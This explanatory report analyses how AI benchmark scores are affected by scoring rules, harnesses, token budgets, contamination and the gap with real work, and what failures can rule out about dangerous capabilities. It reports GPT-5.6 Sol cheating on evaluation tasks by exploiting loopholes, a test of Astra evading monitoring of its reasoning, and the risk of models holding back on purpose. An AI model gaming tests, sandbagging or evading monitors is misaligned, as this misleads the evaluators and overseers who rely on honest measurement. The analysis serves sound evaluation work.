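METR considers none of these figures robust. They depend on which attempts it recognised as cheating and on how it counted them. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite. The model's rank also depends on how METR counts the attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. At 270 hours, it would be far above both.

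Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Suppose a model solves 12 of the 20 one-hour tasks honestly, fails 3, and cheats on the other 5:

| How the evaluator counts the 5 tasks | Assumption about honest attempts at them | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures | The model would have solved none | 12 of 20 | 1.8 h |
| Left out | It would have solved 80%, as on the other 15 | 12 of 15 | 6.8 h |
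| As successes | It would have solved all 5 | 17 of 20 | 11 h |

A model can cheat on a task it could have solved, so counting cheating as failure tends to underestimate its ability. Counting it as failure still makes sense for measuring usefulness, because someone who needs working software gains nothing from a program that only fools the tests. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated is fair if it cheats whenever it notices a loophole, however hard the task is. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining tasks are the ones it finds easier, and the estimate is too high. Counting cheating as success credits the model with hours of human work it did not do. The model may have shown skill at finding loopholes, but the human baselines don't measure how long people take to find them.

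An evaluator can avoid these assumptions by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. If the model in the example then solves two of the five, its success rate is 14 in 20 and its horizon is 3.2 hours. METR believes the prompts and exact task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions may help, as long as every model gets the same ones.

METR's standard rule also makes it hard to compare models that cheat at different rates. A successor that is no more capable than Sol but never cheats would probably get a longer horizon and so appear more capable. Any cheating that METR misses counts as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high. METR had access to Sol's full reasoning, which makes cheating easier to detect. Such access may help less with later models, since OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked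 it to evade monitoring.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### What the harness lets a model remember

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, explains that the score measures how efficiently a player learns. For each level that a model completes,

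level score = (actions by the human baseline / actions by the model)²

with a cap of 115%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the human baseline is the median player among those who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

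A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, because many people never finish a game. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, only 6 of the 12 who tried one public game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave its results under two harnesses, with different amounts of reasoning:

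| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies and loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning and to summarise the conversation when it gets long. Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run with the Standard harness.

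With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because the model did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. If so, the scores with this harness partly measure how well Astra records its thinking in those replies.

The argument for using Astra's 62.7% is that it can be compared fairly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both models used the same harness. On that comparison, Astra scored about eight times as high. ARC Prize also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. OpenAI's launch table instead put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and explained Astra's harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, repeated that comparison without the caveat.

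The 99.9% score is the better evidence of what Astra can do, because OpenAI trains and sells its models with these features on, and a user who wants the best result has no reason to discard the model's reasoning. The features contain no advice about the games, and any developer can use them. They also raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol's 7.8% comes from a non-public set, so comparing it with 38.3% exaggerates the effect of the harness.

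Astra's score of 99.9% is too close to the maximum for the test to rank it against its rivals. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. But a harness made for one test can contain much of the solution. ARC Prize had researchers write harnesses based on three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game but left it at 0% on a fifth.

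Action counts can still measure some further improvement. Astra needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, but the score cap hides most of that advantage, and a model that needed 90% fewer would score no higher.

The choice of harness often matters much less. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* recalls that METR found no significant difference between its own harnesses and the companies' coding tools, Codex and Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that all but the largest gap in success rates between harnesses could be due to chance, although the harnesses differed in cost and speed. ARC-AGI-3 unusually requires a model to learn over many moves, so losing its earlier reasoning lowers its score more.

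### How the budget moves a result

A model that runs out of tokens, time or money fails the task, even if it would have finished with a little more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, on the institute's suite of narrow cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

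When a test limits how many tokens a model can use, the model runs out first on the longest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs. If a one-hour task takes a million tokens, a limit of 2.5 million stops the model on every task longer than two and a half hours. The token limit then sets the test's ceiling, and a more capable model can raise its result only by using fewer tokens.

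AISI deliberately set the limit of 2.5 million because, without it, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their horizons. A tight limit is another way to keep an old test suite useful, because it lowers the scores enough that they differ again. However, the resulting horizon understates what a model could do with a higher limit.

How much a larger budget helps depends on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The last column of the table divides their average gains by the number of times the budget doubled:

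| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

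The gain on Terminal-Bench looks small only because its budget rose by just over a third. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, each worth 8 points.

Some of the gain comes from letting models resubmit answers. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and a single correct answer was enough on every benchmark except HealthBench, which gives partial credit. In half of the attempts, models received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Evaluators should report results with and without feedback separately, because few users can tell a model immediately whether its answer is right.

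Because of these effects, a score is best given as a curve against the budget. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate on its cyber tasks by about the same number of points, so a logarithmic scale suits the budget axis. To tell whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

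If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, its score is growing by 10 points for each tenfold increase in budget. Growth below 1 point per tenfold increase is treated as a plateau. If growth is above that, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. On AISI's simulated company network, Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, and AISI saw no plateau.

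An evaluator can plot most of the curve of success rate against token budget from existing runs. In February, METR (2026) did this by counting each run as a failure at every token budget below the point where it finished. A sudden jump near the limit would have suggested that the models were rushing to submit unfinished work. The method can't measure performance beyond the limit, and a model that knows it has a small budget may work differently.

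Evaluators should also report how the model used its token budget along with the curve. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed agents from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that their solutions kept improving, but more and more slowly. Eventually, starting several fresh attempts produced larger gains than continuing a single one.

Limits on actions work in the same way. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. ARC Prize considers the effect negligible, since a slower solution would earn at most 4% for that level. But players must complete the levels in order, so a model stopped on an early level also loses the later ones, which it might have solved quickly. ARC Prize's testing policy also limits each run to $10,000, but all of Astra's runs on the non-public games exceeded that. Anyone comparing Astra with another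 model may want to check whether that model was allowed to spend as much.

### What exposure to similar tasks does

Training can raise a model's score on a test even if the model has never seen the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles like those in a test, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successes. After millions of such puzzles, a new one of the same kind differs little from what the model has already practiced. The score rises, but the model may be no better at learning something unfamiliar, which is what the test is meant to measure. Keeping the test puzzles private does not prevent this if they resemble the public ones.

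ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. Those tests represent colours by numbers. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the test or say which number stood for which colour. This is good evidence that the model had trained on the test's public material, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that training.

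For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones. It also tracks the gap between scores on the public games and scores on the semi-private ones, which it sends to companies' models under agreements not to keep the data. ARC Prize says a narrowing gap could mean that the semi-private games have leaked. To detect a leak this way, an evaluator must know how large the gap would be without one, but ARC Prize describes the public games as materially easier in its paper and as harder in its testing policy. Sol's higher score on the public games could therefore come from easier games or from earlier exposure to them.

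Fresh items are a more direct test, because a model can't have trained on material that did not exist yet. On the recent version of ExploitBench, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Sol's drop fits the standard logistic curve if the recent items are 4.1 units harder. On the same curve, a model that solves 39% of the recent items would solve about 98% of the old ones, which is close to Astra's result. The scores therefore give no sign that exposure to the old items helped Astra more than Sol, though it may have helped both. Astra's large lead on the recent items also shows that its improvement did not come only from remembering old vulnerabilities.

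An evaluator can separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty by comparing old and fresh items that are equally hard, judged, for example, by how long people take to solve them. Detecting a drop in score from 90% on the old items to 80% on the fresh ones requires about 100 items in each set.

### Checking a high score

It makes sense to read the transcripts of the hardest successes first. An evaluator can recalculate the result without each success in turn and start with those whose removal changes it most. This review should come before any increase in the budget, because a longer attempt gives a model more opportunities to cheat.

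If the first harness did not preserve the model's reasoning, the next check is to rerun the test under one that does. The second run has to include the tasks the model already solved. If a model has an even chance on every task, retrying only its failures would raise its score from 50% to 75%, even if the new harness had no effect.

The evaluator can then raise the budget and continue only the attempts that ran out, since a larger budget doesn't undo a success. If a fair number of these attempts now succeed, the original score reflected the budget as well as the model, and the evaluator should keep raising the limit until the score stops rising or there is no money for further runs.

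These checks produce several scores for one model, and a developer may be tempted to publish only the best. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University accuse OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions in search of the highest score. One of the changes at issue was in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which rose from 98.6% in a draft to 99.9% at launch. Those figures match the adapter results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to its best setting. But choosing a setting by its score still biases the published result upward. If six settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average.

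The remedy is to choose the main conditions before the test and publish the results under every scoring rule, harness and budget tried. METR did this for the scoring rule when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported all three time horizons, identified 11.3 hours as the result of its standard method, and warned readers not to rely on any of the three.

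## How to check high scores against real work

A model can earn a high score honestly, with a good harness and a generous budget, and still do badly at the work people want done. Most tests consist of self-contained tasks that a program can mark. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that the goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Evaluators need results from real work to learn how much these differences matter, because adding harder tasks of the usual kind doesn't show it. OpenAI and Google published some results from real work in the autumn of 2026.

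### OpenAI's record of its own research

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These tasks are requests that OpenAI's research staff made during ordinary work. An earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) explains the original method. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

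The November figures come from an updated method and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), count only successes without human intervention. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that share still held in October, a 35% success rate without help would correspond to at least 70% when successes with help are also counted.

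The unaided rate may be too low, because a researcher may step in to change the goal or save time when the agent would have finished anyway. It may also be too high, because a classifier could miss mistakes in work that appears finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such mistakes can take people a lot of effort to correct. Uncertain outcomes also make the rate less precise. If the classifier labels 20 of 100 tasks uncertain and 46% of the other 80 successful, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

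Success varied far more between types of work than between the two lengths. The table gives OpenAI's unaided rates for August to mid-October, including two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report:

| Type of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
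| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of all requests and the rest were code for running models, the average would rise from 30% to 47%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and its September report found notable growth in monitoring and technical help.

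Delegation may also have changed in the other direction, toward more ambitious tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who had asked for at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's researchers also delegated more ambitious tasks within each length band, their agents improved by more than the figures suggest.

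Agents can be useful even if their unaided success rate is modest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. They are judging their employer's product, but a preference that strong is hard to dismiss.

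### From an index score to a 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that the time horizon on real tasks, at an 80% success rate, is 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

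The conversion from index to horizon rests on two numbers. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about 4 hours, and among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with roughly every five ECI points. For a newer model, this gives

implied horizon = 4 hours × 2^((model's ECI − Mythos Preview's ECI) / 5)

Working backwards from Naam's ratios shows what he must have assumed about the newer models:

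| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on real work | 16 min | 9 min |
| Naam's ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Horizon implied by the index | 8.8 h | 6.2 h |
| Doublings beyond Mythos Preview | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| ECI points beyond Mythos Preview | 5.7 | 3.1 |

The last two rows would change somewhat if Naam started from a line fitted through all of METR's models instead of from Mythos Preview.

### Where the gap comes from

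Extrapolation explains little of it. Even if no model had improved on Mythos Preview's 4 hours, the ratios would still be 15 and 27. An error of two points in a model's ECI would change the implied horizon by a factor of only 1.3. The implied horizons also stay within the range of METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Naam also cites an estimate outside that range, by Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who puts the best models at 30 to 40 hours. Before METR's November update added longer tasks, the longest took people about 30 hours.

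A second possible cause is that the two kinds of horizon are based on the speed of different people. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners, and the difference could be as large as the tenfold figure Naam gives for specialists. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to its own researchers, METR's horizons need to be shortened before the comparison. The ratios of 15 and 27 would fall to 5 and 9 if those researchers were three times as fast as METR's baseliners, and to 1.5 and 2.7 if they were ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier instead estimated times for an ordinary programmer, METR's horizons need no correction.

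Witkin suspects that hourly pay also slowed METR's baseliners, but METR paid bonuses for success and speed as well. On a task that took four hours on average, someone on $75 an hour would earn $75 by dawdling for an extra hour but could lose a $300 bonus for the fastest time. Hourly pay is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters more. A rough check is to draw a logistic curve through OpenAI's two published rates, treating the tasks in each band as if they all had its middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours):

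| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The October slope is only 0.46 per doubling of task length, so the 80% horizon is one-eighth of the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, METR reports a horizon of 4 hours at 80% and at least 16 hours at 50%. Without any extrapolation, the gap between METR's suite and OpenAI's work is about 15-fold at 80% and at least 7-fold at 50%. Because 7-fold is a lower bound, the gap at 50% may be as large as the gap at 80%.

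On real work, many failures probably have little to do with how long the task is. Unclear requests lower the measured horizons just as faulty test items do, and they shorten the 80% horizon by a larger proportion than the 50% horizon. If a tenth of the requests were impossible, excluding them and refitting the curve would raise October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26 and its 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 3.0.

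Two rates are a weak basis for an 80% horizon. If October's rate were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would hardly change in either case. Naam had more length bands, so his estimate should be more reliable. His 16 minutes also includes an upward adjustment that this calculation lacks, so the exact match is partly a coincidence.

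Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecast from METR's chart. The two-band curve also gives slow growth at 80%, with a doubling time of about 19 months between March and October. At 50%, however, the horizon doubled about every five months, close to the roughly four months that METR's suite has given for recent models. So whether the horizon on real work is falling behind METR's depends on the success rate required.

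The largest uncertainty is the mix of tasks. With October's slope, the difference between 79% success at monitoring and 25% at code for running models corresponds to a 39-fold difference in task length. Monitoring requests may be shorter, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, the choice of tasks alone could produce a gap as large as Naam's if a suite included more of the work that agents do well.

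Naam's figures are good evidence that agents often fail at short pieces of real work, but they don't show that benchmarks exaggerate a model's ability on a given kind of task by a factor of 33. A several-fold gap at 80% seems likely to remain after the corrections, but nobody can say how large it is without knowing whose working time OpenAI's estimates describe.

### The dispute over realistic tasks

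Witkin considers the way METR timed people a bigger problem than its choice of tasks, but he also criticises the tasks as contrived, citing METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every task. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. The environment stays the same unless the model changes it.

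METR's researchers scored every task of a minute or longer on 16 such features, which they call messiness factors. No model solved more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to real software engineering.

That result is from early 2025, and METR says time horizons grew about sixfold in the following nine months. If success on messy tasks follows a curve with the average slope from METR's original suite (0.6), a sixfold longer horizon would raise the success rate from 30% to 67%. Running current models on the same tasks would show whether it rose that much. A fair comparison would also match messy and tidy tasks by length, since messy tasks may be harder partly because they are longer.

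A METR researcher who helped write the original paper accepts much of the criticism. He warns that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what people can delegate, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human work that remains, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated.

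The horizon also applies only to certain kinds of task. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. Its software tasks require little knowledge of an existing project, whereas an employee's tasks usually require a lot. METR's suite also has no tasks that involve other people, though most projects that last months do. He adds that developers can train models on anything a program can mark, so tests of this sort tend to overestimate performance on real work.

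He still stands by the long-run growth rate, and this is his main disagreement with Witkin, who thinks METR's benchmark is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. If real work always lagged the benchmark by the same factor, the benchmark would still give the right growth rate, and the gap would only be a delay. A 15-fold gap is 3.9 doublings, or about 16 months at four months per doubling. Naam grants that exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap, so his claim that the gap is widening matters more than its size. OpenAI's data cover too short a period to show whether it is widening.

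### When people mark the work

Automatic marking can overstate success even on realistic tasks. According to *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. If maintainers rejected half of all passing changes whatever the task length, even a model that passed every test would succeed only 50% of the time and have no 80% horizon. To tell how much of the rejection rate is due to the model, we would also need to know how often maintainers reject changes written by people.

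METR has begun to test models on work that only people can judge. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues gave models tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

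METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet in the same account, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". These statements can both be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to want to use it. In that case, the designs have improved, but METR still has to write its own evaluations.

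A verdict of "not useful" on an AI's work means more when graders also judge people's attempts, without knowing which work is whose. If only one in five first drafts by METR's own researchers were useful, there would be about an 11% chance that ten AI designs of the same quality would all fail.

Progress on such tasks is also hard to quantify. The step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no unit, so it can't yield a doubling time. Graders may also become stricter as they get used to better work. Including some unlabelled old designs in every new round would reveal a change in standards. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

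AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more demanding test, which its researchers call a shadow evaluation. They took the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave them to agents, with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

The agents' logs show that both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. They had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. When they reviewed their own work and found problems, they added caveats instead of trying another approach. A program that scores only the final result would have missed most of this behavior.

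Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail, since they are compatible with an acceptance rate of up to 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. On the other hand, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs alone, so few evaluators could run many such tests.

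### Measuring the gap

An organisation that uses AI agents can measure the gap between their benchmark scores and their performance on its own work. It should draw tasks at random from everything its staff did over some period, including work that nobody gave to an agent, because otherwise the result depends on what people already trust the agents to do. For each task, it should save the instructions and files as they were at the start. Before seeing how the agent did, someone who knows the work should estimate how long the task takes.

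People can't mark every result, but they can check the automatic marking. Suppose a classifier marks 92 of 200 tasks as successes, or 46%. Experts then check 40 of these successes and 40 of the failures, without seeing the classifier's verdict. They agree with 34 of the successes (85%) and find that 4 of the failures (10%) were in fact successes:

corrected success rate = 0.46 × 0.85 + 0.54 × 0.10 = 44.5%

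The classifier's mistakes nearly cancel here, but they might not with other error rates. The 95% margin of error is about ±9 percentage points, including uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the small number of expert checks. Some tasks should go to two experts, because the correction is only as good as their agreement on what counts as success.

When a new model arrives, the organisation can run it on the tasks saved from the previous round and on new ones. The saved tasks show how much it improves on the previous model, and the new ones show how well it does the work people have now. Without the saved tasks, a change in what people delegate can look like an improvement in the model, as it may have in OpenAI's figures.

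Some staff should also attempt a few of the benchmark's tasks. If they finish METR's eight-hour tasks in two hours, the organisation should divide METR's horizons by four before comparing them with its own.

The organisation can then publish the model's time horizon on METR's suite beside its horizon on the organisation's own work, using the same success rate for both. If the 80% horizons are 4 hours on METR's suite and 16 minutes on the organisation's work, the uncorrected ratio is 15. If the organisation's staff are four times as fast as METR's baseliners, correcting for their speed reduces the ratio to just under 4. Readers need both ratios, the margin of error and the success rate for each type of work, because a manager who delegates monitoring to the model can expect very different results from one who asks it to write new code.

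## How to report a lower bound and decide on it

A developer that wants to release a model with light safeguards has to argue that the model can't do certain dangerous things. Only failures on the right kind of task can support that argument, so high scores don't help, however realistic the test is.

### What a failure can rule out

Suppose a developer worries that its model could take over a well-defended company network. It can test the model on a simulation of that attack, or on an easier or harder one:

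| Test task | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Easier: take over a network with no defences | The dangerous ability may or may not be there | It is probably absent |
| The dangerous task itself, in simulation | It is there | It is probably absent |
| Harder: take over several defended networks in one attempt | It is there | It may or may not be there |

Easier tests are cheaper to build and safer to run, but they can't rule anything out once the model passes them. A failure supports the developer's case only if the model had a fair chance to succeed and did not hold back on purpose. The dangerous task must also require the easier one. For example, a model that can't find a way into a network might still take it over if a human accomplice gives it a password.

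To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails and that are no harder than the dangerous task. As models improve, fewer such tasks remain, and making the test as hard as possible doesn't solve this problem. Models still fail most of the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, for example, but a criminal doesn't need a model that can prove them.

### Whether the tests will run out by mid-2027

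In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

The prediction assumes that progress doesn't slow down and that existing tests are too easy to measure it. For METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, the second assumption follows from the first. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the best horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 192 hours by June 2027. At a slope of 0.6, a model with that horizon would solve about 83% of 30-hour tasks, the longest in the suite. It would fail too few of them to show that it couldn't do a month's work.

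The November update to METR's suite is harder to dismiss because it also dates from 2026 and has much longer tasks. The best horizon would grow about 3.4-fold between the update's release and mid-2027, so the update could still provide an upper bound if it has enough tasks much longer than the horizon reached by then.

The wider conclusion that developers will have no upper bounds at all needs two more premises, that nobody can build new tests fast enough and that no other kind of evidence can replace those tests. The first is plausible given what human baselines cost. On the second, the METR researcher found weaknesses in three alternatives. Controlled studies of how much AI helps people take months, outsiders may distrust a developer's survey of its own staff, and audits with access to company data were still at an early stage.

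The best reply came from a commenter, who suggested running a pilot study on a comparable real task that needs doing anyway. Nobody has to invent such a task or know its answer in advance, and it is as hard as real work. No one can run a pilot of a biological attack, but the idea suits AI research. The worry there is that models will speed up work that developers do every day, and developers can measure whether that is happening.

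Such a measurement avoids a test's ceiling, but it may not be reassuring. As the METR researcher also pointed out, once models are dangerous, no accurate measurement will show that they are safe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September it declared that the model had reached that level. A developer that uses both kinds of statement lets readers see whether it considers the evidence inconclusive or has concluded that the model reached the level.

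Anthropic's case that its models could not automate AI research changed more gradually. In February, Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out this ability in earlier models. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and all of them said no. If they were a random sample, up to about 17% of all the company's researchers might still disagree. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would still measure only staff opinion.

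Anthropic's February risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic has also asked staff how much faster they work with AI. *wunan's shortform* quotes a summary of one system card. According to the summary, the tests of AI research were all close to saturation, and the speed-ups that heavy users reported had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave much higher answers. One commenter doubts the figures because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

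By autumn, the system cards included estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. An acceleration has no maximum score, so this measure can't saturate. But it describes the company rather than a single model, and only the company has the data needed to calculate it.

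Code output offers a partial check from outside. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. A simple model shows how such a calculation can work:

research output = √(code × other work)

If researchers do as much other work as before, eight times as much code yields √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. If the new code is twice as wordy, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and research output doubles. Kwa assumed the code was as good and as concise as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even a correct figure for each researcher would not give the speed of the whole company, which also depends on computing power.

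### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcounts and code output, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings about 23 months of earlier progress. The ends of the interval correspond to 18 and 34 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference from the 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card to new models that Anthropic had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using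 AI to speed up its own development?*

METR itself judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the index's interval because it also allows for doubts about what the index measures. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary, lists these doubts. The index may overstate the acceleration because it favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also be too low, since it has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects grew.

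The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that Anthropic trained Mythos on a much larger scale, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he reads the scores as an acceleration of only 1.4x, which is below the index's interval but within METR's range. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez reports the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish.

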